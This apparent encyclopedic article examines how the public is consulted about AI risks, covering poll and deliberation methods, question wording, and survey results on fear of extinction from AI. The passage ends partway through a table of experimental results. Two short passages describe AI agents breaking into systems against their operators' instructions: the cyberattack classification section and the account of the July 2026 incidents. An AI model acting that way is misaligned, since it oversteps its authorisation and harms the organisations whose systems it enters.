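# Public Consultation on AI Futures and Long-Term Risks

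## How the public is asked about AI, and what the answers can show

Public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) means asking ordinary people what they hope for and fear from the technology, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups all run consultations. Some put a few questions to a thousand people by telephone or online, while others bring a few dozen people together for several days. The subjects range from harm that AI already causes, such as fraud, to catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, such as the loss of human control over AI or human extinction. Nobody has lived through such a catastrophe, and some respondents will first hear of it from the question itself, so how organisers ask probably matters more than it does for familiar subjects such as bus fares or school hours.

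### Why organisers ask

One reason to consult the public is legitimacy, since people may accept a hard decision more readily if they could follow and influence it. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, makes this argument in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes*. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, applies it to the United States, where nearly eight in ten people think government regulation of AI is urgent but few agree on what should come first or whom to trust with it. The evidence that consultation restores trust is limited. Rose cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who credits new online tools and a change in official communication with raising citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also had a change of government in that period, and the pandemic began, so it is hard to credit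 consultation with the whole rise.

Organisers also want information about values. An engineer can estimate how often a system will fail, but engineering cannot determine how many failures people should accept in return for a faster diagnosis. Rose proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts work out the technical means. This division is less clear for catastrophic risks, because how high a catastrophe should rank depends partly on its likelihood, which the public would normally rely on experts to estimate.

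A more practical motive is to find out what people will accept. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, gives an example in *Priorities for public insight in research and innovation policy*, an account of plans for 2024. Staff who commissioned workshops on new kinds of aircraft explain that early discussion helped them design something the public would want, which they preferred to persuading people afterwards. Consultation with this motive can turn into promotion. Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, the rulebook of a British government programme for such workshops, excludes exercises that only seek support for a policy already made. The OECD goes further and advises officials to consult only where the answers can still change the decision, because otherwise they may damage the trust they hoped to gain.

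### The methods

In an opinion poll, an organisation asks a random sample of a population the same questions to estimate what the whole population thinks. Respondents answer alone, usually within minutes. The OECD distinguishes polls from surveys open to anyone, which are often unrepresentative.

In a written consultation, a public body publishes a proposal or a list of questions and invites comments by a deadline. This is cheap to set up, and anyone can reply. Organisations reply more easily than individuals because they have the time and staff to draft a submission.

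In a public dialogue, members of the public discuss a technology with specialists in facilitated workshops, usually without a binding vote. Under the Sciencewise rules, the workshops must connect to a coming policy decision, which ministers then make themselves.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery (sortition), usually balanced to match the population by age, sex and region. Members spend several days learning about a subject, discussing it and voting on recommendations. The Swiss citizens' assembly of 2025 is one example.

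James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, pollsters survey a random sample and then invite its members to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians. Afterwards they answer the original questions again. Ideally, a control group that did not attend also answers them.

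A wiki-survey is an online survey in which people vote between pairs of statements and can add their own for later visitors to vote on. Respondents may cast one vote or several hundred. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, took the name from Wikipedia, whose readers can also contribute content.

Finally, in a scenario exercise, participants react to or write descriptions of possible futures. A group might discuss a decade in which companies hand most of their decisions to AI systems. The description gives people something concrete to talk about, but its writer has already decided what goes wrong.

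These methods differ in four design choices, which the table sets out in their usual form.

| Method | Who takes part | Who sets the agenda | Information | How participants judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Random sample | Pollster or client | Usually only the question | Mostly item by item |
| Written consultation | Volunteers | The public body | The published proposal | In their own words |
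| Public dialogue | A varied group of recruits | Organisers, sometimes with participants | Briefings and specialists | In discussion |
| Citizens' assembly | Sortition | Usually the commissioning body | Several days of evidence | By vote on recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | Random sample | Advisory committee | Briefing papers and experts | Item by item, before and after |
| Wiki-survey | Usually volunteers | Organisers first, then participants too | Usually little | Between pairs |
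| Scenario exercise | Varies | Whoever writes the scenario | The scenario | Varies |

### Who takes part

Volunteers are the easiest participants to recruit, but their answers are the least reliable guide to what the wider public thinks. The OECD cites research in which open invitations disproportionately drew people who were older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. An open invitation to discuss AI might also attract people who work with it or campaign about it.

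Sortition is meant to correct for this. Organisers send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to random addresses, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, with quotas for traits such as age, gender and location. But people still choose whether to accept, and quotas for age and gender do not guarantee a balance between those who find AI fascinating and those who find it boring.

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by chance, and pollsters express the likely size of that difference as a margin of error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the example of a governor whom 58% of a sample approve of. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where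 p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. If pollsters drew many samples and calculated a range this way for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

Suppose that half of a random sample agree that AI could one day escape human control. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 points, which matches the figure in ABC News' *Sampling Error*. The true share therefore probably lies between 47% and 53%. With 40 respondents, the same formula gives a margin of about 15.5 points, or a range of 34.5% to 65.5%, so a vote of 22 to 18 in a group that size is very weak evidence of which way a country would vote. People who convene small groups mostly want to learn the reasons participants give and the proposals they can agree on after hearing each other out.

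The margin-of-error formula assumes random sampling, so it does not apply to volunteers, however many there are. It also covers only the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations* warns that readers mistake the margin for the total error, when it leaves out error from people the pollster never reached, people who refused, and people who misread the question. Reported margins therefore tend to understate the total error.

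### Who writes the questions

The questions and topics that organisers choose limit what participants can say. In most consultations, the government defines the issue and writes the questions. In deliberative polls, as Fishkin (2018) describes them, an advisory committee of people with different views draws up the agenda and the briefing papers. Wiki-surveys let participants add ideas for others to vote on. Salganik and Levy report that when the New York City Mayor's Office used one for its environmental plan, officials began with 25 ideas and 1,436 respondents proposed another 464. Officials still had to approve each new idea before others could vote on it.

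A closed question names the risk or offers a fixed list of answers, as when a pollster asks how worried people are about human extinction from AI. An open question lets respondents answer in their own words. The two formats can produce very different results. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election in which some respondents chose the issue that had mattered most to their vote from a list of five, and others named one unprompted. The economy was the answer of 58% of those who heard the list and 35% of those who did not. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it.

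Both figures are valid. The 35% thought of the economy unprompted, and the further 23 points presumably came largely from people who agreed that it mattered once it was mentioned. Similarly, people who don't name extinction when asked an open question about AI may still take the risk seriously, and many who call it worrying in reply to a closed question may not have thought about it before. A closed question can also miss concerns that its writers overlooked. Salganik and Levy describe an experiment on what people value in a job, in which nearly 60% of those who answered freely gave a reply outside the researchers' five categories. Pollsters still prefer closed questions, mainly because the answers are much easier to count.

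Framing is the wording and context of a question. In January 2002 Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should concentrate on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half were offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, and 52% chose it, although it was only a part of foreign policy. People can evidently choose a specific and frightening item more often than the broad category that contains it, so "AI that escapes human control" might be chosen over other concerns more often than "risks from technology" would be. Earlier questions also affect answers. In December 2008, 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in their country, but 88% were when the interviewer had just asked them about President Bush. Pew therefore puts open questions near the start of a questionnaire, before any closed question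 can suggest an answer.

Effects of 10 or 20 points are much larger than a margin of error of 3, and a larger sample does not reduce them. Sciencewise suggests starting with a broad question, such as how a country should provide for its energy needs, before asking whether to build nuclear power stations. Broad questions let participants raise unexpected concerns, but a group can also spend all its time on familiar matters and never reach a remote risk.

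### What participants learn, and what they must give up

Most people have little reason to study a policy question when their own opinion won't affect the outcome. Social scientists call this rational ignorance, and it is the main objection that advocates of deliberation raise against ordinary polls. Information does change people's answers. At a 2009 deliberative poll with citizens of all 27 European Union countries, the share who wanted to do everything possible to fight climate change, even at the expense of the economy, rose from 49% to 61%, according to Stanford University.

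The Stanford centre that runs these events treats the later figure as what the public would conclude if it were better informed. That is a strong claim, and the centre gets part of its funding from fees for the method's trademark. A control group matters because opinion might have shifted in response to that week's news, and Stanford Magazine's *Meet the Deliberative Poll* reports that Fishkin has found differences between participants and control groups. But a control group cannot show that the briefing was fair. Fairness is hard even to define for extinction from AI, because specialists disagree about whether the danger is serious, and someone has to decide how much time each side gets.

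Organisers also choose whether participants rate items one at a time or compare them. Someone who rates ten risks singly can call all ten very serious. A wiki-survey prevents this by showing items in pairs, so that each vote favours one item over another. Salganik and Levy convert the votes into a score for each item from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. If θᵢ is how much a respondent values item i, the chance that she prefers item i to item k is Φ(θᵢ − θₖ), where Φ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two values are equal and close to 100% when the first is far higher. The score is the average of these chances over all respondents and all rival items, multiplied by 100.

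The scores depend only on the differences between the values a respondent gives to the items. Someone who worries a lot about every risk on the list and someone who worries little about any of them contribute identically if the gaps between their values are the same. A low score for extinction would therefore mean that respondents usually chose other items over it, which is no evidence that they find extinction unlikely or unimportant. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) adds that pairwise comparisons suit some subjects badly, particularly those where people can give several options equal weight and a gain for one is no loss to another. For example, a government can pass one law against fraud and another on the control of advanced AI, although ministers' time and money are limited.

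### Long-range risk and near-term harm

Long-range risk means a possible catastrophe from more capable AI, such as loss of human control or human extinction. Near-term harm means damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as fraud, bias, misinformation or job loss. The distinction depends on the kind of damage rather than its timing, so a respondent who expects AI to escape human control within three years has a long-range risk in mind.

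Mass unemployment is hard to classify as either a near-term harm or a long-range risk. Job loss is a near-term harm even when millions of people lose their jobs, because the damage is of the same kind and governments could respond with taxes, benefits and retraining. A question belongs with the long-range risks if it describes machines that do nearly all work and a population with no income of its own and no remaining way to influence the people or systems in charge. That outcome would be a catastrophe, and it would take far more capable AI to bring it about.

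AI-assisted cyberattacks are harder to classify. A criminal who uses AI to lock a hospital's computers does near-term harm, even if patients die. An attack that cut off power and water across a continent for months, and that required more capable AI than exists today, would be a long-range risk. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers against its operators' instructions falls in between. If the damage is modest, the event itself is a near-term harm, but people could reasonably cite it as a reason to fear losing control of AI on a larger scale.

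Survey items seldom distinguish near-term harms from catastrophes. A respondent who ticks "cyberattacks" may be thinking of a stolen password or a ruined power grid. The cautious approach is to count such an item as a near-term harm unless its wording describes a catastrophe, although this will miss some concern about long-term risks.

### What a "yes" can mean

An answer about a risk may express recognition, salience, policy support or personal action, and people who report polls often switch between these without saying so. Suppose a pollster asks Helen, a 45-year-old nurse, whether she worries that AI might escape human control, and she says she does, somewhat. Her answer expresses recognition, which means saying, when asked, that a risk is real or worrying.

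Salience is how high people rank an issue against the other issues they care about. Helen puts AI eighth on a list of ten national issues. AAPOR's *Question Wording* gives a question about the most important problem facing the country as the standard example of an open question. If the pollster had begun with that question, Helen would have named hospital waiting times.

Next the pollster asks about policy support, which means approval of a specific measure against a risk, whether or not the question mentions the measure's drawbacks. Helen agrees that companies should have to pass independent safety tests before they release their most powerful AI systems, but she is against the requirement if it would delay new medical tools by two years. Real respondents react to drawbacks similarly. Pew Research Center reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but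 only 43% did when the question mentioned that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A delay to medical tools is far less serious than a war, so the drop in support for an AI law could be much smaller. Still, a poll that doesn't mention a measure's drawbacks is a poor guide to how many people would support it if they were told about them.

Personal action means doing something about a risk, such as signing a petition, contacting a representative or changing a vote. Someone might tell a pollster that they would sign a petition for AI safety tests, then leave it unopened when it arrives and choose a candidate based on health care at the next election. Pew Research Center notes that people tend to overstate both their charitable giving and their likelihood of voting, so a promise to sign is weaker evidence of willingness to act than a signature.

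The gap between concern and action is the drop from recognition to salience, policy support and personal action. Helen's answers are consistent with one another. She may think the loss of control is possible but improbable, or doubt that her signature would change anything, and she sees the effects of waiting lists every day at work. Support for a policy doesn't reliably show concern about catastrophe, either. Her brother considers the idea of runaway AI absurd, but he distrusts technology companies and supports the same safety tests despite the delay. A pollster who finds 70% in favour of such tests still doesn't know how many of those supporters had a catastrophe in mind.

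## Polls on human extinction from AI

Two polls of Americans, taken eleven days apart in April 2023, gave very different impressions of public fear. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), an online survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. Both figures can be right, since a person can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone, but quoting only one can make the public look either alarmed or indifferent.

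### Naming the causes of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risk from AI, first asked Americans an open question on the subject in December 2022. It recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counted people as aware of the risk from AI if they wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they wrote only "technology".

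According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a fourth survey, published by early 2026. The earlier figures are sometimes misattributed. Longterm Wiki's *Public Opinion & Awareness*, for example, credits the 12% to Rethink Priorities, the research group where Elsey and Moss work.

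With 300 random respondents, the margin of error would be about 3 points at 7% and 5 points at 24%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But Prolific's members are volunteers, and people who take paid online surveys may hear about AI sooner than others. Some participants contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. The Observatory calls the method rough and does not consider the 24% very meaningful on its own, but the upward trend is better evidence than any single figure.

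Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain a similar open question between 31 July and 2 August 2024, also through Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the population. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%.

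That 9% excludes anyone who thinks AI is the fourth most likely cause of extinction. About nine in ten respondents filled all three spaces, so naming AI usually meant leaving out another cause. Readers of the Observatory's results raised the same objection, and added that two people who both rank AI third may have very different probabilities in mind. The Observatory accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much, because it thought few people have three other serious fears about extinction. The British answers make that doubt less convincing, although some people probably wrote a third cause only because the form had a third space.

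Results also change when respondents choose from a list of causes. In a 2023 YouGov poll, British respondents could choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose robots or AI. The American poll that produced the 4% also listed AI, but respondents could choose only one cause, and 42% chose nuclear war. A list reminds people of AI, but a limit on the number of choices can keep them from choosing it, so closed questions don't always produce high figures for AI.

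### Saying how worried one is

Some polls ask respondents how concerned they are about AI causing human extinction. YouGov has repeated its April 2023 question several times, which makes it the most useful record of change. The share of respondents who were concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November. It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov reported an increase in 2025, which Longterm Wiki gives as 37% in March and 43% in June. The share was 45% in YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April.

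With samples of about 1,100, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 5 or 6 points between two polls, so the dip and the recovery are probably real. This assumes that YouGov's weighting makes the people who signed up to its panel resemble the country. Over the full three years, concern hardly changed.

The order of the questions does not seem to explain the high level of concern. In the first poll, the question on extinction came after two others about AI, which might have made people more anxious. YouGov asked it again later that month without those two questions, and nearly half were again concerned.

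Elsey and Moss point out that respondents who say they are "concerned" about extinction from AI may be reporting how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. In their own poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, they asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. The question covers far more than extinction, yet 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. Many of the people who tell YouGov they are concerned therefore probably worry little about extinction from AI in daily life.

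In the 2026 survey, YouGov also asked about near-term harms on the same scale, so the answers can be compared. While 18% were very concerned about extinction, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. Even the lowest of the fifteen other items, the reinforcement of societal biases, reached 37%. The 57% who were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making could have been thinking of a bank clerk who approves whatever the software recommends or of an AI system that nobody can stop. Under the cautious rule for ambiguous items, this item counts as a near-term harm.

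Another YouGov result suggests that people don't weigh these answers very carefully. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from early 2026, found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This was 4 points lower than YouGov's figure for AI a few weeks later, though anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology". The difference is small enough to be chance, but one would expect the broader question to produce a higher figure, since it also covers people who fear nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

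### Saying how likely it is

Results vary even more when pollsters ask how likely extinction is, although such questions seem more precise. In the second of its April 2023 polls, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but set no time limit. According to Elsey and Moss, 17% considered it very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Elsey and Moss asked about fixed periods and included "slightly likely" as an answer. They estimate that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

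The figure more than doubled when the period was extended from ten years to fifty, so the time limit clearly matters. The answer scale probably does too. In another Rethink Priorities poll, Americans gave a numerical probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% might reasonably tick "slightly likely" on one form and "not very likely" on another. A pollster would then count them among those who do not expect extinction, even though a 15% chance that everyone dies would be an enormous risk by any ordinary standard.

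The highest of these figures before the summer of 2026 comes from a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, run for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). At least 24% must therefore have thought it likely both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never surpass human intelligence (63 + 61 − 100). It seems more likely that many respondents judged each statement separately and found it plausible than that they believed a machine less intelligent than people would escape their control, though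 someone could believe that.

Seven months later, the figure in a different poll was about half as high. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, though very few made AI one of their top issues. The lower figure doesn't show that fear had halved, because the second poll covered registered voters rather than all adults and used the words "go extinct" rather than "destroy humanity", which can also suggest a ruined civilisation with survivors.

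### Calling it a global priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults whether they agreed with the statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

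People can agree with the statement without thinking extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could still want governments to work on it, just as they prepare for rare floods. The statement also contains no request for money and no specific law. Disagreement is equally ambiguous. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, often climate change, and some of them may well accept that the risk exists. Only 23% of those who disagreed rejected extinction as an outcome, according to Longterm Wiki's figures.

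The table sets the main questions side by side, with the organisers' words in quotation marks where they are available.

| Type | Question | Pollster, sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, three causes | Events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | Existential Risk Observatory, 300 US residents, December 2022 and April 2023 | 7%, then 12% named AI |
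| Open, three causes | Things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | Elsey and Moss, 1,452 British adults, July–August 2024 | 9% named AI |
| List, one choice | Single most likely cause of human extinction | Elsey and Moss, 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| Worry | How concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, 20,810 US adults, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat |
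| Worry | The same, with "artificial intelligence (AI)" for "AI" | YouGov, 1,099 US citizens, March–April 2026 | 45% very or somewhat |
| Likelihood | Extinction from AI within 10 and within 50 years | Elsey and Moss, 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Likelihood | That AI will destroy humanity, with no time limit | YouGov for Yahoo, 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat likely |
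| Priority | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (first part of the statement) | Rethink Priorities, US adults, June 2023 | 59% agreed |

### "Concern" and "perception"

Ready Research has gathered 1,785 poll questions about AI from 50 countries and sorted them into 37 groups by meaning. Its *AI Public Opinion Polling* reports average agreement of 54% for the group on concern about extinction and 28.2% for the group on the perception of extinction risk. A larger group, on concern about extinction or catastrophe, averages 49.2% across ten countries.

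The obvious explanation is that concern depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Parents can be concerned about meningitis even though they know their child will almost certainly never catch it. Extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it may justify answering "concerned". A question about perception presumably measures only whether respondents think the danger is real or probable.

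This is probably part of the answer, but polls from April 2023 suggest that it isn't all of it. In a single survey, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about extinction and 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, so the choice between worry and likelihood made almost no difference when the questions were otherwise similar. The low figures for likelihood came from Elsey and Moss, who asked about extinction within set periods and offered a finer scale. Ready Research's averages also rest on few questions, three for concern and five for perception, from different sets of pollsters and countries. To measure the effect of the word itself, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and change only that word, as Pew Research Center did with "the war on terrorism".

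### The same gap among AI researchers

Survey results for AI researchers also vary with the wording of the question. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,718 answers by subject. Existential risk, which the paper defines as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%.

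A year earlier, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI had polled 2,778 researchers, with one question on the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, according to Longterm Wiki, and about 40% of researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues sharply criticise that survey for asking researchers to forecast as if they had privileged access to the future, when skill at building AI systems may not help anyone predict what AI will do to humanity. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and that respondents could not frame the risks differently. In their view, the results show very little about the diversity or uncertainty of researchers' opinions.

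The criticism of the forecasts seems fair, because there is no track record of predictions about human extinction to check anyone's skill against. The claim about diversity is weaker, because a survey in which half the answers are 5% or less and about 40% are above 10% does show considerable disagreement. The UCL question is also limited, since it allows only one worry per person. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and regards the malicious use of AI as certain would reasonably answer "malicious use", so the two surveys are compatible.

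The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team counted existential risk separately from worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Added together, the four categories come to 10.4%, about as much as malicious use. That is an upper estimate of long-range concern, because one answer could count under up to three categories and some worries about control are about present systems. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because the team counted related worries separately. Merging the near-term categories would also produce larger totals. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

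O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Researchers who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). Most researchers were evidently more concerned about other things in mid-2024, but the survey offers much less support for the idea that they considered the long-range risks unreal.

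### Judgements that people hold but do not volunteer

In 2008, more American voters chose the economy when they heard it on a list. People may likewise have a view on extinction from AI that they express only when asked about it. Defenders of closed questions can therefore reply that pollsters who want to know what people believe about the danger should ask them directly.

The British results give this reply some support. Climate change scored 58% when people wrote their own answers and 38% when they chose from YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss attribute some of these differences to the number of answers, because nearly all their respondents gave three, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. That should have lowered the figure for AI on the list as well, but it was 17%, compared with 9% when people wrote their own answers. Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons, which they call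 speculative. People may not think of AI by themselves but find the danger plausible once they see it, or they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly.

Elsey and Moss had already looked for signs of embarrassment in their American poll by asking people to guess how many others thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. People who hide an unfashionable opinion may still report honestly that others hold it. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% gave that answer for themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own fear or overestimated everyone else's, and Elsey and Moss say they cannot separate the two effects with their data. Any embarrassment would be too small to explain the difference between 9% and YouGov's 44%.

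The opposite worry is that closed questions create the opinions they record. Survey researchers use the term "pseudo-opinions" for answers from people who had no view until asked. Elsey and Moss warn that this subject may produce them because it is complicated and probably new to most respondents. YouGov's steady results don't rule this out. If a similar share of people find extinction plausible whenever they read the question, the total will stay near 45% even if few of them think about it between surveys.

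Between April 2023 and early 2026, the share who named AI unprompted in the Observatory's surveys doubled from 12% to 24%, while prompted concern in YouGov's polls started and ended at about 45%. Publicity may have mostly reminded people of a danger they would already have acknowledged if asked, which would support the defenders of closed questions. The two series use different samples, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

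Even the open questions prompt people to some extent, because the Observatory's question mentions extinction and the UCL question mentions AI, though neither mentions both. Pollsters can repeat a closed question in the same words to see whether recognition is spreading, but neither open nor closed questions show how much thought people gave their answers. The results also don't indicate how likely extinction is, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it.

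### Polls after the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. This seems like the kind of event that would raise public concern about loss of control. Several pollsters returned to the subject in September, by which time there had been other alarming news. On 8 September a researcher who had worked at both of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning, and soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

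Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's Russian-language report *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded to about two-thirds.

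This 63% is not comparable with the 53% in the Yahoo poll eleven months earlier, because "moderate risk" and "somewhat likely" are different claims. Fear seems to have risen by 10 points if "moderate" answers are included, but to have fallen by 16 points if one counts only the 37% who saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction. Four of the five answers in the Politico poll involve some risk, and people without a firm view may choose "moderate" by default because it is the middle option.

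Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The total of 73% was higher still, and 28 points above YouGov's spring figure. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion, who made up 18% of YouGov's sample and at most 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among YouGov's respondents who gave an opinion, about 55% were concerned. The wording probably explains some of the rest, since Quinnipiac asked about AI that could potentially threaten human survival, which is much less definite than YouGov's wording about AI ending the human race. The summer's news may also have contributed, but these two polls cannot show by how much.

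Only repeated questions can show whether opinion moved, and few were asked both before and after the summer. YouGov's April 2026 poll came too early. Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked the same question for years, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year before, but its interviews ended on 28 June. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March.

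The Quinnipiac comparison is the best available, and it shows no sign that the incidents changed the public's general view of AI. It is weak evidence about extinction, because someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe and still find AI as useful or as irritating in daily life as before. There is not yet good evidence on whether concern about long-term risks rose after July or stayed the same. A new YouGov poll with the old wording could be compared directly with the 45% from the spring, but even a clear increase would not show whether people were reacting to the break-ins or to the September warnings.

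The September polls show more clearly which danger people have in mind. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans who use AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey conducted from 16 to 18 September with 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people who would use it to harm others. These questions don't specify how serious the harm would be, so an answer about misuse could refer to fraud or to a weapon that kills millions.

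## Measuring opinion before and after people hear the arguments

The polls on extinction record what people think at one moment, often about a danger they have barely considered. They can't show what those people would think after hearing the case for taking it seriously. Listeners might become more afraid of a catastrophe or, as some critics fear, care less about the harm AI already does. To find out, researchers can question the same people before and after they hear an argument, or present it to one random group and withhold it from another.

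### The claim that talk of catastrophe is a distraction

In 2023, as governments began to discuss extinction from AI, *Nature* published an editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, describes critics who wanted to push the subject aside in favour of immediate risks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender similarly argued in *Scientific American* that year that speculation about future systems distracts from demonstrated harms and suits the interests of technology companies. They also objected that too much AI research comes from those companies or from industry-funded academics.

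Discussion of extinction could distract from bias or fraud in two ways. Readers might worry less about those problems once they have read about extinction. Or readers might be unaffected, while editors, ministers and funders give their limited space, time and money to the more dramatic subject. An experiment on readers can test only the first effect.

### Three headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran that test on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's near-term harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone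 or politics between newspapers would not affect the answers.

Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiment three times in 2024, with different people each time: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They compared groups with one another instead of questioning the same people before and after the headlines. This has the advantage that participants had no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

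In February, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They called this measure capability, but later decided that it might confuse an outcome's probability with its importance. So in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The June experiment included all three measures. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

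| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect in scale points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
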